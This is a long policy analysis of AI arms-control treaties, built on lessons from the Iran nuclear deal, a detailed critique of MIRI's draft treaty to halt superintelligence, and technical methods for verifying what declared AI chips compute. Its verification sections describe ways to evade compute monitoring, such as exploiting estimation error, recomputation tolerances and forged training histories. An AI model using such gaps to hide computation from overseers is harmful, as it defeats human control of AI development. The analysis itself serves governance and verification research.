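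Defenders of the deal can argue that it taught Iran that compliance would not protect it from punishment. Iran kept within the main limits while it received sanctions relief and for a year after the United States withdrew that relief. The deal had also committed the US administration not to reimpose the sanctions outside the dispute procedure, subject to the separate powers of the president and Congress. The US government later described the deal as a non-binding political arrangement.

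The defenders have the better account of 2018 and 2019. An expiry date more than a decade away was a reason to negotiate an extension, not evidence of cheating. But the American withdrawal does not excuse everything Iran did afterwards. Iran must admit inspectors under its separate NPT safeguards agreement, and *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA Board of Governors, 2026) stresses that Iran cannot suspend that agreement on its own. Bomb damage does not fully explain Iran's refusal, because in the months before the IAEA's June 2026 report, inspectors also had no access to ten declared facilities outside Bushehr that the 2025 strikes had left untouched.

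### Who decides, and what a promise is worth

Any AI treaty would have to specify who can declare a violation. In the Iran deal, inspectors reported the facts, but each government decided for itself what counted as significant non-performance. A treaty could instead require a finding by inspectors or a neutral panel before any penalty begins. This would take longer, and the finding might be wrong, but an accused state would have some protection against a purely political charge. The treaty should also specify whether a state that leaves keeps any rights under it, and exactly which steps an accuser must complete, because the disputes of 2020 and 2025 were about those points.

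The reversed vote would work differently between the United States and China, because either could accuse the other and neither could veto the penalty. Both would therefore have the same reason to worry as Iran. Snapback also restored six existing resolutions, but the Security Council has never adopted sanctions for breaking an AI limit, so negotiators would have to write new penalties.

A reward that one side can cancel at will is worth less to the other from the start. Suppose a state is promised ten years of sanctions relief but sees a one-in-five chance each year that its partner will leave before delivering that year's share. The promise then has an expected value of about 3.6 years of relief. A promise of AI chips would lose value in the same way if the supplier could later disable them remotely.

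The deal let Iran store its surplus centrifuges under seal instead of destroying them, which gave it some insurance. This made the limits easier for Iran to accept, but also easier to abandon later. An AI treaty that sealed surplus chips would involve the same tradeoff. Alternatively, the parties could phase in rewards and limits together in small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other withdraws.

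### When inspection data could guide an attack

Iran has also raised the concern that what inspectors learn could be leaked and misused. In a letter to the IAEA, it objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and stressed that the agency's work must stay confidential, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The article gives no evidence that confidential IAEA data guided the strikes.

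An attacker may not need a leak, though. The IAEA lists seven damaged facilities that held nuclear material before the June 2025 attacks, and Iran had declared all of them. The agency's reports, which often become public within days, also give the amount of uranium Iran has at each enrichment level. The United States and Israel probably knew most of this already from their own intelligence services, but a state deciding what to declare cannot be sure how much its enemies know.

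Attacks can also destroy the knowledge that inspections produced. The IAEA can no longer account for a stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium, though it had verified all but 8 kg of it before the 2025 strikes. The bombing also started on the day inspectors were due to visit the new enrichment plant at Isfahan for the first time.

Declaring the location of a large AI data centre would reveal little. Details of its power supply, cooling and security would be more useful to an attacker, as would knowing which building was training the most advanced model. The Iran deal offers a partial precedent for protecting such details, since its monitoring instruments sent their recordings to IAEA rooms inside each nuclear site. An AI treaty could likewise keep raw data in the host country and let inspectors send out only their conclusions. But even a finding that a particular data centre had broken the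 rules would identify it to attackers as a target.

The parties to an AI treaty could also promise not to attack inspected sites. The IAEA's member states had already adopted resolutions calling armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the UN Charter, and Grossi reminded the board of them on the day Israel's strikes began. American forces attacked nine days later. A promise in an AI treaty would reassure the inspected state only if breaking it brought a penalty, such as the attacker immediately losing its own access to inspection findings.

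## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty that would allow a member, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a data centre in another country to stop the development of superintelligence. The rest of the treaty is meant to make that step unnecessary, through limits on training, a register of chips, restrictions on research and inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's 15 articles with a commentary on each, and describes the numbers in them as guesses for negotiators to revise.

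Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds it with present methods. Most AI researchers are less pessimistic. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues reply that governments would never accept a 10 per cent chance of disaster from a nuclear power station. A government that rejects their premise might still want slower progress for other reasons, such as unemployment or the risk of war, but it would probably not accept restrictions this severe.

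### Limits on training and on chips

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

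Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and measuring it afterwards might be too late. They limit computation instead, and set the limits low partly because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1 million, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation.

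Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using them, because developers have published the weights of many and nobody can recall the copies. The cap on further training is meant to limit how much anyone could improve them. However, the definitions are unclear about whether several rounds of training on one model count together. Ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each fall below the cap but total nine times the cap. Inspectors at a declared data centre would see each round and could refuse it.

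The limit of 16 unmonitored chips follows from the limits on training. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and Scher and colleagues assume that chips achieve 50 per cent of their top speed in practice. Sixteen of them would therefore manage

16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP a second.

At that rate, 16 hidden chips would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and 731 days, or two years, to reach 10^24, the threshold for a banned model. They could break the cap on further training in 73 days, so the 16-chip limit protects that cap much less well than it protects the ban.

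Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. But the draft's definition of AI chips also covers other hardware that someone could repurpose for AI. MIRI puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so about 50 to 160 PCs in one building could reach the limit, and a large gaming café might have to register.

A cheat could also spread the work over many small groups of chips connected through the internet. The draft bans this, but the owner of one group could deny any link to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) added a second test, under which any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total in 16 H100s, must also register. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret network and require five times as many sites. The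 estimate comes from a simulation that extends published experiments to scales nobody has tried. MIRI also concedes that a limit of 16 chips is probably too low to monitor reliably.

### One chip, from factory to destruction

Suppose TSMC makes a new AI chip in Taiwan. Inspectors coordinated through a new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would track the chip from the factory through testing, packaging and assembly into a server. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also jointly cap the world's annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

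Taiwan's disputed status complicates this first step. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

TSMC's customer could normally sell the finished chip to a buyer in any member country, but not to a buyer in a non-member country. The technical body would need at least 14 days' notice before the chip moved and would have to approve the transfer, and inspectors could watch it. The INF Treaty was less strict, requiring a report only after a missile had moved.

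If the buyer had more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, the chip would have to go into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each government would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find and consolidate all such groups and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities, connections and any serial numbers. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days.

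The 120-day deadline conflicts with the plan's own schedule, which is set out in an appendix. Authorities would register the largest data centres on the first day and groups of 100 chips by day 100, but would have two years to register groups of 16. Honest governments would therefore miss the deadline, and their rivals would struggle to tell slow registration from concealment.

Once the chip was running, the technical body would monitor its use continuously, through measures such as resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared work. If the body could not confirm that the chip was doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch it off. This would put the burden of proof on the operator, whereas Iran has kept its nuclear material through long periods when inspectors could not verify it.

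Under the draft, foreign inspectors might get less access to data centres that do national security work and rely more on automated checks there. Scher and colleagues recognise that other members could find this exception unfair. It would also give a government that planned to cheat an obvious place to do so.

A broken chip would count as a working one until its owner destroyed it under supervision and the technical body had a certificate of its destruction. Nobody could salvage parts without permission. A chip missing from the register without a certificate would be evidence of a violation.

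### Banning research

Tracking chips would be of little use if someone could train superintelligence on very few of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability about sevenfold. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, better AI chips and new ways to make them.

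The technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

That boundary would be as hard to draw as the one in the Biological Weapons Convention. A method that makes a drug-discovery model cheaper to train might do the same for a general one. Officials would have to decide such cases one at a time, and scientists might not know in advance whether their work was allowed.

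In the United States, publication bans could also face a constitutional challenge. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether that rule violates free speech.

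American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and any of them could have a useful idea.

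The draft lets a researcher's own government observe their interview to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, so a researcher with something to report might have to do so in front of an official who could punish them. To protect them, the draft adds confidential reporting channels, a ban on retaliation and offers of asylum for researchers and their families. These measures would help most where a researcher could leave the country safely.

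A list of approved training techniques would provide a more objective check. Anyone training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods on the list, and inspectors would read the code before the run started. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done illegal research. The check would catch only people who brought their discoveries to an inspected site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI undetected.

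The draft largely leaves out AI systems' ability to do research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence, so they focused on training and left inference mostly free. Less than a year later, employees of frontier companies were asking the US government to prepare to control the pace of automated AI research. If people can use a permitted model to do banned research, inspectors would have to examine what people use models for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more invasive than checking for new training.

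### Two votes to inspect, one to strike

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The table shows who would have to agree to each major step while those two are the only members.

| Decision | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Start a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site |
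| Tighten a limit in an emergency, for up to 30 days | The technical body's director-general |
| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | The United States and China |
| Find that a member broke the treaty | The United States and China |
| Amend the treaty | The United States and China |
| Attack a suspected superintelligence project | The attacking state |
| Rule afterwards that the attack was unjustified | The United States and China |

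The rule in the first row would give each power a veto over the other's training runs and everyone else's. A run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $10,000 if cost rises in proportion to computation, so the two inspectors might cost more than the training. The technical body could ease this burden by presuming approval for safe categories such as medical technology.

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its voting rule. The convention's council has to vote to stop an inspection, whereas here the United States and China both have to vote for one. Nothing prevents the accused from voting, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Even after agreeing to an inspection, the accused could reject the proposed inspectors, because both it and the accuser must approve the team.

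The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, a stricter limit than the chemical treaty's, which can allow about five days. During the wait, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, which would make it hard to remove chips but not to delete records. If the United States or China were the accused, it would also have had a warning, because it would know of the request as soon as the council did.

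No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. The limit would mainly protect members other than the United States and China, because those two would receive only inspections they had approved, while the others would have no vote.

The two powers would also run their own verification programmes, using satellites and other intelligence sources. Members would promise not to interfere with these programmes or deliberately conceal activities from them, as in the missile treaties. MIRI's earlier draft relied on a more centralised international authority. The November version shifts much of the work to the two powers because Scher and colleagues expect each to insist on doing its own analysis.

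This arrangement gives the two governments privileged access to information about other states. The technical body must give both of them everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. If India registered a military data centre, American and Chinese intelligence would learn its location and equipment, but India would have no equivalent right to information about American and Chinese data centres. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that some states would stay out of the treaty for that reason.

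Intelligence could reveal a suspicious building in China or the United States, but it could not get an inspector inside. The draft also does not treat a blocked inspection as a presumptive violation. A better design would give each power a few inspections a year that need no approval, as the INF Treaty did at declared sites. Each side might use some of those visits to spy, which is a reason to keep the number low and allow managed access.

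### Accusations, attacks and withdrawal

Article XI gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". But the council could not take any of these steps against the United States or China unless that country voted for them.

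Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take protective actions without a vote, whether or not the target had joined the treaty. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy them by military force.

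Under the draft, these attacks must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical, publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. It may not annex territory or try to change the target's government. If the attacker respects these conditions, other members promise not to retaliate. The council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

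Article II makes attacks easier to justify because it presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that secretly trained a model with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 needed, would be presumed to be trying to build it. Bombing the company's data centre might be disproportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it was.

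The threat of attack might deter a small country from cheating. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so each might doubt that the other would dare to strike its territory. In the earlier calculation, q, the chance of punishment after detection, could therefore be low for the two countries whose compliance matters most. If one of them did strike, a promise not to retaliate would be a weak safeguard against war.

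A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable all its covered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. For South Korea or the Netherlands, this could mean giving up a large part of a major industry. A state that left would still be subject to protective actions. Scher and colleagues admit that such rules are hard to enforce, citing North Korea's departure from the NPT.

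A state that planned to build superintelligence might not give notice. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and one of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. Other members would have little time to respond if the state expelled the inspectors.

Destroying existing chips and closing the factories might lengthen that breakout time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues decided that the world would lose too many useful applications of AI. They suggest optional measures instead, such as switches that let each power permanently shut down the other's data centres. The switches would shorten the response time, but a government would have to trust that its rival would never use them in an unrelated crisis.

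### Objections to the draft

The draft would give governments new powers to track researchers, monitor data centres and punish people for publishing ideas. MIRI also wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to continue dangerous work. An authoritarian government could use these powers against its critics, and adopting them might make a democratic government less democratic. Scher and colleagues accept that such abuse is possible but think the current path is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international controls as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly close. Someone who thinks it is a century away would see little benefit in return for the lost freedom.

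A halt would also delay the benefits of better AI, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and that the technical body could permit larger training runs for safe, specialised purposes. These exceptions would preserve some benefits, but a general model that helped scientists in many fields would still be illegal because of its breadth.

The halt could also slow alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Some of that research requires experiments on more capable models, and AI companies hope that such models will eventually do much of it. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be able or willing to solve the problem, and think that building stronger ones to find out would be an irresponsible gamble. If capable but controllable models could speed up alignment research, a treaty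 that banned them would have to last longer, prolonging the danger it addresses.

Other states would have a lower status than the two leading powers. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could change their obligations without their consent. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who leads in AI and allows quick decisions. They also allow for more council members, although each new member would have a veto. MIRI proposes cutting off chips to states that refuse to join and banning imports of their AI services. States that join would get access to shared computing, and poorer ones would get help with the costs.

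Critics may also fear that Article XII would encourage war. Scher and colleagues argue that states already attack programmes that frighten them, and that written conditions would reduce misuse. Their examples include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These attacks show that states are willing to strike, but they are poor evidence that striking works, because the IAEA lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium after the bombing. Scher and colleagues also count it as an advantage that consolidated chips would be easier to disable in an attack, but a government deciding whether to consolidate its chips would see that as a reason to refuse.

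Some scholars doubt that any treaty of this kind suits the technology. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI with human-level general abilities. One alternative it offers is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) addresses a more basic doubt about whether rivals would ever sign. It compares the treaty to wartime alliances, such as the Western powers joining the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, or China's Nationalists and Communists agreeing to a truce to fight Japan. In most of those cases the members faced an enemy that was already attacking, whereas superintelligence does not exist yet and some potential members want to build it. MIRI admits that the threat is less clear and less external than an invading army, but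 expects it to become clearer.

If both governments came to share MIRI's fear, their situation would look more like a stag hunt, because neither would want to cheat. But in a scenario MIRI considers plausible, one government is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other only has enough doubt to hesitate. The treaty would then depend heavily on verifying that the less convinced side complied, and that side could veto inspections of its own sites.

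### A path in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. They sketch a hypothetical path with six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and pay for research on verification.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before large training runs.
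3. They negotiate binding limits and test methods of chip verification together, while other countries make safety commitments.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world develops superintelligence under common safeguards.

The draft treaty sets no date for lifting its restrictions. They might end once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and experts agreed that their methods worked, but it leaves the exact conditions to future leaders.

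MIRI's earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advised against starting with measures that only kept a halt possible, because the danger might not become much clearer before it was too late. The later paper accepts a gradual approach because the political will for a full agreement does not exist.

Delay would make the treaty harder to verify, since companies keep installing chips and improving algorithms. MIRI chose its limits assuming the agreement would take effect within one or two years, but the first START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. The first two stages could begin sooner because they rely mostly on promises and exchanges of information. In the third stage, the United States and China would have to test verification methods on chips they actually use before either had agreed to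 a final limit.

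## Checking what declared AI chips are doing

Counting the chips in a declared data centre does not reveal what they are computing. A 2025 report from RAND, a US research organisation, and two partner institutions describes ways to find out. For the report, Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in fields ranging from computer security to international relations. The report covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, so that governments could leave smaller users alone. Three of its four checks test whether the work declared at a data centre is real, whether it is legal, and whether it is the only large job on the chips. The fourth check, searching for undeclared data centres, needs other methods.

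The idea is older than the current treaty proposals. In 2020, Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote the RAND report, and colleagues from AI companies, universities and think tanks published a paper on making claims about AI development checkable. They called for experts in computer security, hardware and cryptography to work on the problem, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo.

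In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit turned the idea into a scheme for policing large training runs. Each chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a "training transcript" of the code, data and intermediate results. Inspectors would read the logs of randomly chosen chips and ask the developer to show which declared run each snapshot came from. A snapshot that matched no transcript would be evidence of an undeclared run. If a tenth of the developer's chips had logged such a snapshot, a random check of 30 chips would find at least one 96 per cent of the time. The scheme needs chips that keep reliable logs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates this kind of check as requiring research and development.

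### Evidence from chips, cables and power meters

Baker and colleagues sort their methods into six "layers". Three are technical, and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and spies). Each layer could cover all four checks once fully developed, so a state that used several would have backups.

| Technical layer | What it records | Can existing data centres use it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
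| Security features in the chip | The code and data that went in and the results that came out | Only if the chips' built-in security is good enough | A rival may control the chips' design or manufacture |
| Network taps | Data passing between machines | Yes between servers, but taps between individual chips need redesigned hardware | The volume of data, and working out what it means |
| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Yes | Imprecision |

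The first layer starts with secure boot, which allows only approved system software to run on a chip. That software could issue an attestation for every job, identifying the code, the data and the resulting model or text. A counter inside the chip would record how many attestations had been issued, so that the owner could not delete one without detection.

Features built into the chips can monitor more than any outside device, but the verifier would be relying on chips that its rival owns and may have designed. These features also have a poor security record. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Engineers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

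A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to existing data centres at several points, from the links with the outside world to those between machines inside. A connection between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap would have to keep samples or short summaries. If the data is encrypted, the owner would have to provide the keys in a secure setting. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to prove that a cluster ran only the declared work, even with all the data.

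Physical sensors are simpler. A power meter can help show how heavily the chips were used, but it cannot identify a model or its training data. Precise measurements might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

### One training run from start to finish

Suppose a developer declares that it will train a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days. A check that combined several of these methods could work like this:

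1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the unfinished model's weights. It sends the verifier a hash of each checkpoint and of the code and training data. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. It does not reveal the contents, but it changes if anyone alters the file, so the developer cannot substitute a different file later.
2. Network taps send the verifier hashes of the data entering and leaving the cluster. The developer keeps the data itself.
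3. Once the verifier has the hashes, it picks segments of the run at random. A segment is the training between one checkpoint and the next.
4. The developer loads the files for those segments into a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides have secured. The cluster confirms that the files match their hashes and then repeats the training.
5. The cluster compares each result with the checkpoint that the developer recorded.
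6. The verifier works out how much chip time the declared run needed and looks for time left over.

Random selection reduces the computation needed for checking. If the run has 1,000 segments and 50 of the records are false, recomputing 60 segments gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, using 6 per cent of the original run's computation. Saving ten times as many checkpoints would make each segment a tenth as long, so the same 60 checks would take only 0.6 per cent, but the developer would have to store far more data.

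The number of checks needed to catch false records depends mainly on the share of records that are false, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a developer who misreported one record in 1,000.

A successful recomputation shows that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next. It does not quite prove that the developer trained the model that way, because someone might invent a false training history for a model made by other means. Baker and colleagues therefore add conditions to make forgery impractical. The starting weights and the order of the training data must be verifiably random, so that the developer could not have chosen them to produce a particular result. Each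 checkpoint should also show signs of memorising the data it was most recently trained on.

Researchers have run only limited experiments on these defences, and someone may find a way round them. A random data order is also incompatible with some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data as it trains. This is a serious gap because developers use reinforcement learning heavily for frontier models. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data, but researchers still need to develop a test for that.

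If the record passes these checks, the trusted cluster can test whether the run obeyed the treaty. It could count the operations, search the training data for banned material or run safety tests on the finished model. Fixed tests would require their designers to anticipate every kind of run. Human auditors could adapt to unexpected runs, but they would learn the developer's secrets. AI agents could also adapt, and the two sides could wipe the agents' memory afterwards. In 2025 Baker and colleagues were unsure when agents would be reliable enough. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for MIRI, includes "inspector agents" in its design.

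The same approach works for inference. The verifier picks some of a model's past answers, and the trusted cluster runs the declared model on the same prompts to see whether it gives those answers. This requires the developer to keep users' prompts, which may conflict with privacy law or its promises to customers. The developer could limit the risk by deleting prompts after a few days, or by letting large customers store their own. Baker and colleagues roughly estimate that storage would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of inference.

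### Why honest results differ

Two honest runs of the same code on the same data can produce slightly different weights, because computers round their results and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and finishes with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips do huge numbers of additions in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and the other requests in the same batch.

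One solution is to remove the variation. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating inference exactly, with a remedy for each. For example, the developer can record the random numbers the model used to choose its words, and the verifier can rerun a whole batch of requests instead of one. Whole-number arithmetic also helps because its additions need no rounding. Some of these remedies could slow the chips down. Training is also harder to repeat exactly than inference.

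The alternative is to accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that requires stored data to match its hashes exactly but lets recomputed numbers differ within a set tolerance. The system can therefore run on ordinary hardware.

Engineers could set a tolerance by rerunning honest segments many times on approved machines and measuring how much the results vary. Suppose the differences follow a bell curve with an average of 2 units and a standard deviation of 0.5. A limit of 3.5 units would wrongly fail about one honest segment in 740. Verifiers who checked 10,000 segments a week would get 13 or 14 false alarms. Raising the limit to 4 would cut that to about one every three weeks, but would also give a cheat more room to make small changes. Rerunning failed segments would rule out many chance failures without raising the limit.

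Baker and colleagues cite some training experiments in which the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. These results are encouraging, but a state with time to prepare could look for violations whose effects stay within the tolerance allowed for random differences.

Cankaya's design treats a file that is missing or does not match its hash as an outright failure by the developer. A recomputation that gives the wrong answer starts an investigation instead, because the cause could be a false declaration or faulty equipment. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on investigative steps that end in a finding of either error or malice, but leaves those steps for others to work out. Without them, a cheating developer could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and an honest developer could be punished for a real malfunction.

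### Accounting for the remaining chip time

Recomputation checks only the work that the developer declared. To detect an undeclared job on the same chips, the verifier has to estimate how much computation those chips could have done.

As an illustration, take the 10,000 chips from the declared run and suppose they are H100-equivalents. Each can do about 990 trillion operations a second (990 TFLOP/s) on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they would do

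10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

A 10 per cent error in this estimate is about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP. That is enough to hide a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit above which MIRI's draft treaty bans training.

Such an error could easily arise. Suppose the verifier assumes that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, but the developer's engineers have secretly reached 44 per cent. The declared run would take only 27.3 days, leaving 2.7 days for undeclared work. The verifier could prevent this by assuming 44 per cent, but an honest developer that managed only 40 per cent would then appear to have 2.7 days of unexplained chip time.

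This calculation follows the simplest of three approaches that Baker and colleagues describe, which assumes that the declared work ran efficiently. The second estimates the number of operations from the chips' power use, but the power needed for an operation depends on the type of calculation, the movement of data and the temperature. Chips also sometimes repeat a calculation because that is quicker than retrieving the stored answer, so the verifier would have to limit how much of the total a developer could explain as repetition.

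The third approach compares the chips' power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared job. It could reveal a change of activity that doesn't show up in the total. However, the verifier would need to know what pattern the declared job should produce on those chips, and a cheater might be able to imitate that pattern.

The same percentage error also hides more computation in a larger data centre. With 100,000 chips, a 1 per cent error over the same month would hide a run of 10^24 FLOP. A method that always underestimates would leave the same share unexplained every month, like the faulty scale at a plutonium plant.

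Baker and colleagues accept this limitation. They think external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation, probably in the early years of a treaty. At the speed assumed above, even 2,000 chips running for two months would do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times MIRI's limit. Baker and colleagues' system therefore fits a treaty with a much higher limit, and enforcing MIRI's would need more precise evidence from taps or the chips themselves.

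Taps could also make a hidden run less useful. The gateway that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose would monitor every cable between the cluster and the outside world. A developer could still train a secret model on the cluster, but would struggle to send out the weights, or the model's answers, without leaving traffic that the declared work could not explain. The gateway works only if guards and inspections ensure that data cannot leave any other way.

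### From designs to pilots

In a July 2025 Oxford report, Harack and colleagues asked which AI agreements would be verifiable under pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms might soon do much more with the same chips. They also assumed that a treaty might have to cover secret military and intelligence work in detail.

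| Type of agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Detect and respond to emergencies involving computation | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

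The agreements that Harack and colleagues consider verifiable with existing hardware are about sharing or pooling resources. The "yes" in the fourth row, which covers limits on training, depends on work that had hardly begun. Harack and colleagues envisage simple monitoring devices in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to analyse the evidence in private. Their pessimistic assumptions make the forecast more credible, but it depends on equipment that nobody had built at full scale.

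By 2026, engineers were building small versions of these verification systems. Amodo is working on a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also developing ways to wipe a chip's memory, which would remove any hidden model stored there.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid, a start-up, is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, as they do their normal work. The equipment must determine where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model is loaded on them. A team from the institute will then try to defeat it, using a plan that Lucid cannot review in advance. The results will become public even if they are embarrassing.

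Neither announcement gives any test results, but Lucid has published its targets. One is to estimate the chips' computation from their power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent, though an error of that size could still hide a run of 10^24 FLOP in the earlier example. Lucid says that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to go from two servers to 100,000 chips. The project's most useful feature may be its independent attackers. According to Lucid, a review of the field by Amodo found that adversarial testing of recomputation had not started. The review also found good progress on algorithms, but rated recomputation server security, tap installation and physical security as not on track.

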